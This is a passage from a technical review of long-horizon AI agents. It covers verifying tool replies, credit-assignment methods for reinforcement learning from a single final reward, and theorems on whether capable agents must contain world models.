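At best, such a check alone could return the agent to its no-evidence score, which was 52.0 in the calculator test, compared with 83.0 with a working tool. To do better, the agent would need another source of evidence, as when the importer's buyer compares the flattering supplier scorecard with the share of each order shipped. A poor predictor would also reject correct replies that differed from its predictions, which are the replies an agent needs most.

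Yang and colleagues tested a rough version of this check by telling six models to compare tool replies with their own knowledge. When search results were wrong, the share of false answers fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but when results were correct, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the models to verify conflicting replies with further tool calls lowered the share of false answers only to 70.0%, but did not reduce accuracy. The extra calls helped little because repeating a search returned the same false result.

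Other studies use parts of this idea. *ToolGate* (2026) recorded what an image-reading agent would have answered before each tool call. In 309 cases the agent was right and the tool was wrong, and in 43 of these (13.9%) the agent gave up its correct answer after seeing the tool's output. *RSure-Agent* (2026) found that agents analysing satellite and aerial images carried at least 82% of tool errors into later steps. It adds a separate verifier that checks each reply before the agent reads it. *Seer* (2026) trains a simulator to predict tool replies. It uses the predictions to estimate the value of a call and compares them with real replies only in selected cases.

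None of these studies had an agent commit to a prediction before each tool call and trust the tool less after a mismatch, then compared its results with those of the same agent answering from memory. They leave open whether such an agent would do at least as well with the tool as from memory.

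## Training agents on one reward at the end of a long task

Long and colleagues' beer-game player learned by trial and error over many complete games, and other agents can train in a similar way before deployment. The training program adjusts the agent's policy to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is often a single number, such as 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one, and it arrives after dozens or hundreds of actions. Even a perfectly accurate score does not solve the credit-assignment problem of working out which actions led to the result.

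### The same credit for every step

Most of the methods below build on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a credit, which researchers call its advantage:

credit = (attempt's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes everything the agent wrote in an attempt more likely if the credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO compares attempts only with each other, so it doesn't need a critic, a second model that predicts how well the agent should do. Critics take up a lot of memory and are hard to train when rewards come only at the end. The drawback is that every step of an attempt gets the same credit, as Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Credit*.

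For example, suppose an agent has to find the year in which the architect of a town's library died, and it makes four attempts.

| Attempt | First search | Next step | Answer | Score | Credit for every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Architect's name | Opens his biography | Correct | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Architect's name | Opens his biography | Copies his year of birth | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | History of the town | Finds a link to the biography by luck | Correct | 1 | +1 |
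| 4 | History of the town | Opens a page about another library | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

Attempts 1 and 2 start with the same good search, but training rewards it in attempt 1 and punishes it in attempt 2, where the only mistake was copying the wrong date. The poor search also gets +1 once and −1 once. Both searches total zero, so these attempts don't show which is better.

The difference appears over many attempts. If the agent uses each search equally often and succeeds 70% of the time after the good search and 30% after the poor one, the good search earns an average credit of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 and the poor one 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Uniform credit therefore gives noisy rather than misleading feedback about each step, and more attempts are the right remedy, though the number needed can be very large.

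### Why longer attempts teach less

If an attempt's score is the number of good decisions in it, and each decision is good half the time, then one decision changes the score by 1. The combined effect of 10 other decisions has a standard deviation of about 1.6, and that of 100 others has a standard deviation of 5. To measure the effect of one decision with a standard error of half its size, the agent needs about 40 attempts in the first case and 400 in the second. The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the length of the task.

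All-or-nothing scores make this worse. When every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the credits are zero and the group teaches nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

The table assumes that the agent gets each step right 95% of the time and that one wrong step ruins the attempt.

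| Steps in the task | Attempts that succeed | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 47% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5% | 17% |

Real agents can often recover from a wrong step, so the decline is usually less steep than this. Still, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 47 credit-assignment methods, concludes that credit assigned to a whole attempt becomes increasingly uninformative in tasks of 100 or more turns.

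### Judging steps in hindsight

One way to identify which steps mattered is to have the agent reassess them once it knows how the attempt ended. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called HCAPO, which adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the likelihood h that the model now assigns to each action it took. An action's hindsight ratio ρ is its h divided by the average h of all the actions in the same attempt, kept within fixed limits. If an attempt has three actions with h values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

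Each step then gets a value Q, and the method adds a second term to GRPO's credit:

Q = ρ × γ^(T − t) × R

credit = GRPO credit + ω × (Q − average Q) ÷ standard deviation of Q.

R is the attempt's score, T − t is the number of steps left, γ is a discount for distance from the end, and ω sets the weight of the second term. The averages are over the attempts in the group.

This formula doesn't help the good search in attempt 2. If a failed attempt scores R = 0, Q is zero for all its steps, whatever their ratios. HCAPO mainly changes how credit is divided within successful attempts. Even there, it drops negative corrections, so the poor search in attempt 3 keeps its +1, while the more useful steps can earn more.

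The ratio is also a rough measure. In the theory behind the method, it compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome. Tan and colleagues use the average for the attempt instead of the probability without that knowledge, so an obvious action can score higher than a surprising one that decided the result.

The tests of HCAPO used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away, and WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to buy an item that matches a description. With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO's success rate was 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 66.1%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains were 14.2 points on ALFWorld and 11.7 on WebShop. Scoring the actions took only about 8% of the training time. On WebShop, HCAPO's agents finished in about 5.8 steps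 on average and GRPO's in about 7.8, which suggests that the method discouraged useless steps.

However, Tan and colleagues took the GRPO figures from earlier papers instead of running both methods side by side. An older method, GiGPO, scored 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop, almost as high as HCAPO.

### Comparing steps taken from the same place

GiGPO compares steps across attempts. It groups all the steps at which the agent saw exactly the same observation, and gives each one the credit

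(later reward − group's average later reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's later rewards.

Suppose ten attempts reach the architect's biography and nine of them answer correctly. The average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the attempt that copies the wrong date gets (0 − 0.9) ÷ 0.3 = −3 for that step. Its opening search is compared with all the attempts at the start of the task. If half of those succeed, the search gets −1. The mistake now gets most of the blame, although the good search still gets some.

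*Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of progress that can offset this remaining blame. For each step, the method estimates the value of the agent's position from how other attempts turned out after reaching it, then credits the step with the change in value over the next two steps. In the example, the value rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.9 on the biography page, so the search earns credit for a gain of 0.4 even though the attempt fails later.

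The method also addresses a form of partial observability, in which two attempts reach the same page with different histories. One agent may have already found the architect's name, while the other reached the page by luck. When the method calculates the averages, it gives more weight to attempts with similar histories. Replacing these weights with equal ones lowered success by 3.7 points on ALFWorld and 2.6 on WebShop.

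With the 7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 97.4% on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop, up to 15.4 and 6.5 points above GRPO. These gains imply that GRPO scored about 73% on WebShop, almost as much as HCAPO did in Tan and colleagues' study, so part of HCAPO's apparent advantage may come from a weak GRPO baseline there.

Whole-attempt credit is still useful alongside step credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested different mixtures of the two on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Whole-attempt credit alone reached 85.9% success, step credit alone 84.6%, and an equal mixture 93.1%. Giving step credit more weight wherever the agent's response was unusually improbable raised success to 96.9%, but assigning the same weights to steps at random lowered it to 88.5%. Each figure comes from one trained model and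 is the best result among the checkpoints evaluated during training, so the winner's curse inflates it. The inflation was probably small for the adaptive mixture, whose final checkpoint scored 96.1%.

All these comparisons require different attempts to pass through the same observations. This happens often in a household with a few rooms or on a website with a fixed set of pages, but rarely in open-ended research, where each search can return a different list. In one set of experiments on difficult search questions, GiGPO did worse than plain GRPO with both models tested.

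### Scoring turns by progress

Those experiments come from Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, who score each turn without looking for a match in another attempt. (A turn here is one tool call and its result.) They take a frozen copy of the model, show it the record of the attempt so far, and measure how probable it considers the correct answer. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the words in the correct answer, the remaining gap is

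d = −ℓ + 0.1,

and the basic reward for a turn is ln(d before the turn ÷ d after it). A turn that halves the gap earns ln 2 = 0.69, regardless of the size of the gap.

Suppose a good search reduces the gap from 5.0 to 2.5, a repeated search leaves it there, and a misleading page raises it to 3.0. The rewards for the three turns are 0.69, 0 and −0.18, which add up to ln(5.0 ÷ 3.0) = 0.51. This total depends only on the starting and ending gaps, so an agent can't collect extra reward by adding useless searches. The full method also spreads credit over three turns, because a search may only list the page that a later turn opens. It gives the last few turns an extra share of the final result.

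The final credit adds the turn reward, multiplied by 0.2, to GRPO's credit. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Each failed attempt then has a GRPO credit of −0.58, and the good search in one of them gets −0.58 + 0.2 × 0.69 = −0.44 with the basic reward. Training still punishes it, only less. But when all eight attempts fail, GRPO's credit is zero, and the turn reward gives the good search +0.14 instead of nothing. In this calculation, the method helps most on tasks the agent can't yet solve. (In a separate test of different weights, the values start at 1 and the best result is at 3. Either that test used another scale or the turn reward counted for much more than this.)

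The learning curves fit this explanation, because the agents trained with turn rewards began to improve earlier than those trained with GRPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions over a fixed collection of documents, Qwen3-4B answered 7.2% correctly before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. The corresponding figures for a larger Qwen3 model were 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. Tao and colleagues trained all the methods on the same data with the same tools, which makes this a fairer comparison than HCAPO's. They treat small differences in their ablations as a rough indication, because they ran each ablation only once.

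The method works only if the trainers know the correct answer and can write it in a few words. That is easy for a question like "in what year did he die?", but the importer's purchasing problem has no such answer. A buyer could make a good decision in week 5 whose benefit appears in week 9 without any piece of text becoming more probable.

Yin and colleagues instead have the agent identify its own important turns. When its record grows too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that provided key evidence. Training increases the credit of turns cited in a successful attempt. The increase is larger if other successful attempts cited similar turns and no failed attempt did, but there is no increase if a failed attempt also cited them. Turns cited repeatedly and only in failed attempts can get a heavier penalty. This method can't help the good search in attempt 2 either,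 because it never reduces a penalty. It beat the strongest competing method on BrowseComp-Plus by 8.5 points with one model and 5.6 with another, but the test had only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions.

### Restarting from a saved morning

Another way to reduce the delay is to start the agent closer to the end of the task. If a simulator can restore the task's state from any moment, the agent can make several attempts from that point. Everything before the restart is identical across these attempts, so it can't explain any difference in their results.

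Bansal and colleagues did this with their produce wholesaler. They took recorded quarters played by leading models in four of the six businesses, chose a morning between day 60 and day 85, and replayed the record up to that point. Qwen3.8-27B then played the rest of the quarter four times, with the same random events each time. Each continuation scored 1 if it finished without errors and earned more than the recorded run, and 0 otherwise. The credit was

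(score − share of the four that scored 1) ÷ share of the four that scored 1,

so a single winner among four got +3 and each loser got −1. The table shows one group that restarted on day 60, when the cheapest supplier had become unreliable. The recorded run had lost $3,632.

| What the continuation did | Short deliveries | Quarter's result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered 1,364 kg in the first three days | 19 kg | −$2,725 | +1 |
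| Ordered 956 kg in the first three days | 30 kg | −$2,883 | +1 |
| Switched off protection against short deliveries | 110 kg | −$3,725 | −1 |
| Ran out of cash after heavy emergency buying | 60 kg | −$3,737 | −1 |

Scoring only wins and losses discards information. The last two continuations fell short by about $100, but they got the same credit as a run that collapsed. The reason for using win-or-lose scores was that one crash can distort credit based on dollars. With dollar scores, a continuation's credit was its profit minus the average profit of the other three, and a crash counted as a loss of $65,000. If one of four continuations crashes and the others each lose $4,000, each survivor gets a credit of about +$20,000, far more than any real difference between them. On the same starting mornings, the share of continuations that finished without crashing fell from 100% to 69% with dollar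 scores and to 94% with win-or-lose scores.

Restarting shortens the task, but every action from the restart to day 89 still gets the same credit, and that stretch can cover 30 mornings. The method also can't correct decisions made before day 60, because those are fixed in the recorded run.

It would be easier to use the same records to train a model to copy the successful runs. The researchers tried this with an earlier model, Qwen3.6-35B, training it on 65,235 tool calls from 44 profitable quarters. In 17 of 24 continuations from day 60, it broke down with malformed tool calls or overlong output, and it never beat the recorded run. One likely reason is that the records left out most of the reasoning behind the calls, so the model learned to imitate actions without learning the reasons for them.

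### A large change in behaviour and an uncertain profit

The training run had only four updates of 16 continuations each. Only 8 of the 16 groups contained both wins and losses, so the model learned nothing from the other eight. Bansal and colleagues tested the model on the sixth business, which they had kept out of training, for 12 quarters before training and 12 after, with the same instructions both times.

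Before training, the model turned on customer protection and later switched it off again an average of 5.8 times a quarter, compared with 1.0 times after training. In its worst quarter, the untrained model drew the wrong conclusion about its customers from one normal onion order after a partial short delivery. It then issued 31 commands to switch off protection over two days, which led to 441 kg of short deliveries. In its reasoning, the model recognised the effect of shortages on sales about as often after training (85.6% of shortages) as before (84.7%). Training therefore seems to have narrowed the knowing-doing gap by making the model act more steadily, without improving its diagnosis.

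The effect on profit is much less certain. The trained model lost $4,495 a quarter on average and the untrained one $5,984. The difference is $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of quarters, bringing it down to half of $1,489 would take

12 × (1,133 ÷ 744.5)² ≈ 28 quarters

for each policy. That is seven years of real trading under each one. Even then, if the true gain were exactly $1,489, a test that required two standard errors would detect it only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 56 quarters each, or 14 years.

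The calculation assumes that the quarters are independent. Real quarters probably are not, because a wholesaler keeps the same customers and suppliers from one quarter to the next, so the true number could be higher. The simulated quarters also all came from a single business, so they could show whether the gain was real there but not whether it would carry over to another wholesaler. The trained model did better in all four comparisons of this kind from the two businesses used for validation and testing, which adds some support.

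Saved mornings also make comparisons more precise. Before this training, the researchers compared two sets of instructions by having the model continue from the same 24 mornings with each. The better set added $959, with a standard error of $332, so this smaller gain was much easier to tell apart from chance.

Training also didn't fix the buyer's main weakness. The trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases at the local market, while GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190 in the same business. About 90% of that spending came when a regular supplier had an affordable offer available. The researchers suspect the cause was a rule in their own instructions, which told the model to keep only as much stock as it could sell before a markdown. Following protection commitments more consistently is expensive when a buyer holds too little stock to meet them. To fix this, the model would have to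 change the orders it places early in the quarter, which it can't learn to do from restarts at day 60 or later.

### When one final score is enough

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) questions whether any of these repairs are needed, arguing that the limits others have found in outcome-only training come from the training set-up. The first problem is small groups of attempts, as in the table of useful groups. If the agent solves a hard task 5% of the time, only 34% of groups of 8 attempts contain both successes and failures, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Earlier studies with small groups found that hard tasks harmed training and removed them. The paper argues that the groups were too small for the agent to learn from such tasks.

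The other problem is drift, in which the agent settles into a few patterns that have worked and stops trying anything new. This happens because an interactive environment usually has a limited set of tasks, so training keeps repeating them.

In AppWorld, an agent writes code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, and hidden tests check the result. The only reward in training was 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. Training raised Qwen3-14B's average success rate on new tasks from 22.8% to 79.5%. Allowing longer attempts at test time raised the average to 83.2%, and one run reached 86.9%. Retrying alone couldn't match this, because the untrained model solved only 58.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. The same approach improved Qwen3.5-9B from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, though weak tests probably let some wrong patches through.

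These results depended on several conditions. The researchers changed one at a time and retrained the model on AppWorld.

| Change to the training | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|
| Use each batch of attempts for two updates instead of one | −17.4 points |
| Use groups of 8 instead of 32 | −16.4 points |
| Remove the penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour | −7.0 points |
| Remove the hardest tasks | −6.0 points |
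| Average the learning signal by attempt, which gives long attempts less weight | −5.4 points |
| Give partial credit for passing some of the tests | −1.8 points |

Each row is a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The run with groups of 8 had a quarter as many attempts in total, so its result could be due to group size, less practice or both.

The approach also needs an agent that succeeds occasionally from the start. If the agent succeeds once in a thousand tries, even a group of 32 attempts will usually contain no success to learn from. The score must be accurate too, so the researchers left out attempts that failed because a server crashed, which would otherwise have counted against the agent.

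Above all, this approach needs a very large number of attempts. Training ran for 90 rounds, with 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks per round, or 259,200 attempts in total. If each attempt took a real quarter at a wholesaler, running them one after another would take 64,800 years. By comparison, Bansal and colleagues had 64 continuations of at most 30 days.

The case for outcome-only training conflicts less with the evidence for finer credit than it seems to. The Tao et al., Han et al. and mixed-credit studies all used groups of 8 attempts, a size at which *Explore More, Drift Less* predicts that whole-attempt credit will do badly. None of them tested GRPO with groups of 32, so finer credit may partly be a substitute for more attempts. The table also supports this, since partial credit led to slightly worse results when groups were large. But the AppWorld training limited attempts to 50 turns,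 so it doesn't show that larger groups would be enough for tasks with several hundred turns, where the agent might never succeed.

### What fast retries depend on

A training program can make 259,200 attempts only if it can easily copy the environment and reset it after each attempt. For a business, that requires building a simulator first. Bansal and colleagues could reset their simulated business to a given morning because they had already written rules for how it works, including how quickly restaurants reduce their orders after short deliveries. The trainers therefore needed a world model, even though the agent did not have to build one.

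Other fixes depend on prior knowledge in less obvious ways. TRACE needs the correct answer, and *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) changes the environment's feedback during training. For example, when an agent connects a wire in a simulated science experiment, the ordinary message may confirm only the connection, while the enriched one adds that part of the circuit still has no power. Only someone with access to the hidden state can write such a message. Training with enriched feedback raised average scores in the ordinary environment by 2.8 points across two models and three training methods. It may also have made agents too willing to follow cues, since one model's score fell from 41% to 34% on tasks where the agent had to notice that the user had left out necessary information.

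An agent trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. The trained wholesale buyer protected every customer from the first day of all 12 test quarters, which suits simulated restaurants that leave after repeated short deliveries. In normal quarters, where they don't leave, the business lost $3,557 on average under the trained buyer but earned $5,218 under GPT-6 Astra. If real restaurants were more forgiving than the simulated ones, the training would teach a buyer to overpay for protection, and more attempts in the same simulator would only strengthen the habit.

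## Does long-horizon success require a model of the environment?

Roboticists disagreed about world models long before language models were used as agents. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) criticised early mobile robots that sensed their surroundings, built a two- or three-dimensional model of them and planned their movements in that model. These robots were extremely slow, even though they relied on large external computers and worked in spaces that engineers had adapted for them. Most of the computing time went into sensing and building the model. One of the robots, the CART, failed because shadows shifted as the sun moved, which caused errors in its estimate of its own position.

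Brooks concluded that a robot cannot obtain a complete internal model of the world but can act competently without one. In a companion paper, he argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a doorway again at every step has little need for a stored map of it.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that appears to contradict him. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains a world model, and the longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate that model must be. They conclude that a general agent has to learn how its environment works.

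Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term for many things, including learned simulators and video generators, and that some regard even a policy as implicitly containing a world model. Brooks was attacking complete models that a robot builds and consults as it acts. Richens and colleagues mean any set of transition probabilities, accurate to within a known error, that an outsider could work out from the agent's choices. Brooks also approved of designs in which engineers reason formally about an agent's beliefs and then build simple circuits that do no such reasoning, and an agent built this way could satisfy both sides.

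His robots also had the advantage of immediate feedback from their own movements, which many agents lack. A buyer can see what is on the shelves today, but not what will be there in three weeks.

### Goals, depth and the failure rate

The theorem concerns an agent in a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The agent always sees which state it is in, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.

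A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. Each sub-goal must happen now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The theorem doesn't require a perfect agent. It requires that, for every goal of depth n or less,

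agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − d) × best possible chance of success,

where d is the agent's failure rate relative to the best agent. If the best agent would succeed 60% of the time and d is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. A goal that nobody could achieve reliably therefore doesn't count against it.

### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a supplier delivers on time with probability 0.7, and a researcher wants to find out whether a buying agent has learned this. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It succeeds if it presses a red button and then at most k of its next ten orders arrive on time, or if it presses a blue button and then more than k do. The first press commits the agent to one of the two.

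| k | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after blue | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The researcher asks the question for every k from 0 to 10 and notes where the agent switches from blue to red. The best agent switches at 7, so the researcher estimates the probability as 7 ÷ 10. The agent's first press is enough for this estimate, so it never has to place an order.

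A less competent agent's choices give a less precise estimate. With d = 0.5, the agent may press either button at k = 6 and k = 7, because the worse button there is more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. It must still press blue at 5 and red at 8, so it switches at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. With d = 0.1, it must press the better button at every k in the table.

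In general, if P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate from the agent's choices is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

The table gives this limit for P = 0.5.

| Depth of goals (n) | d = 0.1 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The formula is easier to understand as a number of observations. Each order in the example takes two sub-goals and the button takes one, so goals of depth 101 allow 50 orders. Someone who watched 50 deliveries and counted would have a standard error of 0.071 when P = 0.5. The limit on the agent's error is that figure divided by √(1 − d), or 0.075. An agent competent at goals of depth 101 therefore knows roughly as much about the supplier as someone who has watched 50 deliveries. The table also shows that an agent can perform poorly and still contain a good model if its goals are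 long enough. At a depth of 1,001, even an agent with only a tenth of the best agent's chance of success must have the probability right to within 0.07.

The theorem guarantees less about rare events, and mistakes about occasional disasters can be the most harmful. At depth 101 and d = 0.1, the limit on the error for an event with a 1% chance is 1.5 percentage points, so a competent agent may treat the event as impossible. For the 6% weekly chance that a queue starts to build at the importer's port, the limit would be about 3.5 points.

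The earlier "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) is well known for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller doesn't act at random, which is also true of a controller that does the same thing in every state.

### Reconstructing a model in practice

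Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible outcomes per action. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random moves, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With the maximum depth set to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 moves to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average.

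Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents rather than from sampling noise. With 10,000 moves spread over 100 combinations of state and action, each combination gets about 100 tries, and an estimate of a 20% chance from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average.

The experiment is weaker evidence on the main dispute because its agents learned an explicit model and planned with it. The results show that an outsider can reconstruct a model from an agent's behaviour, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model ends up containing one. The argument for that claim rests on the proof.

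### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful result at a depth of 1, where its formula divides by zero. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a separate result for agents that pursue only goals the very next state must satisfy. Even if such an agent is perfect, no method can recover any information about the size of a transition probability from its choices.

This is because a one-step agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely. A café owner choosing between two signs to bring in more customers tomorrow would pick the same sign whether the chances of success were 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probabilities.

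This is also the setting where trial and error works best, because the result of each action arrives at once.

### Agents that randomise or can't see the state

The theorem covers only agents that see the whole state and never act at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, but the extended result is weaker than the title suggests.

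If an agent randomises, its choices can reveal less about what it knows. In the supplier example, the chances for red and blue always add up to 100%, so an agent that tosses a coin succeeds half the time. This is always at least half as often as the best agent, so the coin-tossing agent satisfies d = 0.5 without knowing anything about the supplier. The extended theorem therefore requires d to be below 0.5. Its estimate is also less precise. For P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the limit on the error rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

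For agents that can't see the state, the proof relies on the goals having no deadline. After pressing a button, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and place an order there, and it will repeat this until it has placed all ten. So the only decision that matters is the first press, which requires the agent to know which outcome is more likely but not which state it is in. The result shows that a competent agent knows the transition probabilities, but not that it keeps a belief state like the one the importer's Bayes filter computes.

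Cifuentes acknowledges these limits. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to the agent's observations and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false. Most of the agents in the earlier cases faced costs or deadlines, so we can learn little about them from the extension.

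One part of the paper does strengthen the original theorem. The red and blue goals combine many sequences, since ten deliveries can be on time or late in 1,024 orders. Cifuentes shows that for agents that don't randomise, simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between three on-time deliveries in a row and five late ones in a row.

### What is left of the claim that agents need a model

The theorem supports only a limited form of the claim that long tasks require a world model. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent might respond correctly to every situation out of trained habit, without predicting results. An agent with an accurate model may also plan badly and fail, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it diagnosed the port congestion correctly but stopped ordering.

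The theorem also doesn't specify where the information comes from. In the experiment it came from 10,000 random moves, and the beer-game player that Long and colleagues trained learned from many complete simulated games. Language models can also get this information from their training text, which, as Zhu notes, is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. So trial and error in training is one of the main ways to get a world model, rather than an alternative to having one.

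The theorem does rule out an agent that arrives in an unfamiliar environment with no information about it and succeeds at many long tasks on the first attempt. Where nobody can learn an accurate model beforehand, Richens and colleagues expect agents to need some learning on the job, and the environment limits how fast they can learn. A wholesaler whose mistakes take three weeks to show up can learn from about four trials a quarter if each has to wait for the result of the last.

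The theorem doesn't cover an agent with only one job, so it isn't contradicted when fixed rules beat more capable models at a wholesaler. The importer's choice between Suez and the Cape shows why a range of goals matters. After a crash in ship counts, choosing the Cape wastes $3 a unit if the alarm is false, and choosing Suez wastes about $2 if the closure is real. The Cape is better whenever the chance of a real closure is above 60%, since the expected losses are equal at that point (3 × 0.4 = 2 × 0.6). At these prices, a rule of always taking the Cape after a crash is right if the chance is above 60%, and an observer learns only that it probably is. If freight prices changed from week to week, a buyer would need a much more exact estimate of the chance to choose well every time, and an observer could work out that estimate from the choices.

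Ordinary business decisions like those in this example can indirectly test whether an agent knows the probabilities, if the decisions vary enough. This suggests an answer to the objection that the proof's goals are close to direct questions about probability, so it is unsurprising that an agent that does well on them knows the probabilities. Whether everyday tasks vary enough is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

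Two of its other assumptions fit the simulated businesses badly. A bankrupt company can't return to its earlier state, and the software company's customers change their tastes over time. Richens and colleagues think realistic environments are likely to demand even more of an agent, but they haven't proved it. They note that coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose port queues and freight rates always rise in the same week. An agent could achieve every goal in that environment without knowing which causes the other, but if the government began to subsidise freight, the agent would need to know.

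### A lock with 30 choices

Theorems about goals without deadlines don't account for how long success takes. Cifuentes gives an example with three states, two of which look the same. To reach the third, an agent must take one action in the first state and the other action in the second. An agent that follows a fixed rule based only on its latest observation takes the same action in both and never reaches the third state, while an agent that acts at random always reaches it eventually.

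Trial and error that eventually succeeds can take a very long time. Suppose an agent has to pass through 30 states and only one of two actions is correct in each. If a wrong action leaves the agent where it is, choosing actions at random takes 60 moves on average. If a wrong action sends it back to the start, the average is 2³¹ − 2, or about 2.1 billion moves.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the harsher version a combination lock. In the usual form, each try consists of 30 choices between two options, and the agent gets a reward only if all 30 are correct. There are 2³⁰ combinations, so an agent that guesses needs about 1.07 billion tries on average, which would take 34 years at one try per second. If the agent had guessed on all 259,200 attempts in the AppWorld training run, it would have had a 0.02% chance of succeeding at least once. Until the first success, training on the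 final reward alone would teach the agent nothing.

The lock is far easier to open if the agent can see its position in the sequence. Suppose a display shows how many correct choices the agent has made so far, and a wrong choice ends the try. The agent can then avoid any choice that has ended a try. It fails at most once at each of the 30 positions, so it opens the lock by the 31st try. If it also repeats the choices it knows are correct, it needs 16 tries on average.

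Kearns and Singh (2002) proved a much more general result in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm keeps a model of the parts of the environment it has explored well and uses that model to earn rewards or to reach parts it has explored less. When the agent can see its state, the number of actions it needs to perform near-optimally grows only polynomially with the number of states, even if actions have random results.

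But the visible lock doesn't require a world model. An agent could keep a table with one number for each choice at each position, starting every number at 1, the value of opening the lock. It always picks a choice with the highest number. If the choice is wrong, it changes that number to 0. If the choice is correct, it copies the highest number from the next position, which is still 1. This agent also opens the lock within 31 tries, because it makes each wrong choice only once. Its table records how promising each choice is, but not which state will follow. Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* that a more careful version of this method, which favours choices it has rarely tried, is efficient in general.

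Blind retrying fails on the visible lock, while the agent with a map and the agent with a table both succeed. Both agents remember what happened at each position and deliberately try what they haven't tried yet. An agent that learned only from the final reward would need hundreds of millions of tries, even if it never repeated a failed combination.

### When the observations contain no information

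Now suppose the display is blank and every try runs to its 30th choice. A failed try then rules out exactly one combination. After m different tries, the chance that the agent has opened the lock is m ÷ 2³⁰, whatever method it uses. An agent that never repeats a combination still needs about 537 million tries on average.

Modelling doesn't help here. An agent with a perfect Bayes filter would conclude after each failure that all the remaining combinations are equally likely, so it would have no basis for choosing what to try next. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) proves a general lower bound for POMDPs. With A actions and H steps, the number of tries that any learner needs can grow in proportion to A^H, even though the lock has only about two hidden states per step.

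Information from outside the lock does help. If someone tells the agent that the combination encodes a date in the past hundred years, about 36,500 possibilities remain. The agent could not have learned that the combination is a date from any number of failed tries, because the feedback doesn't reveal it. A model helps here only because it includes what someone already knew.

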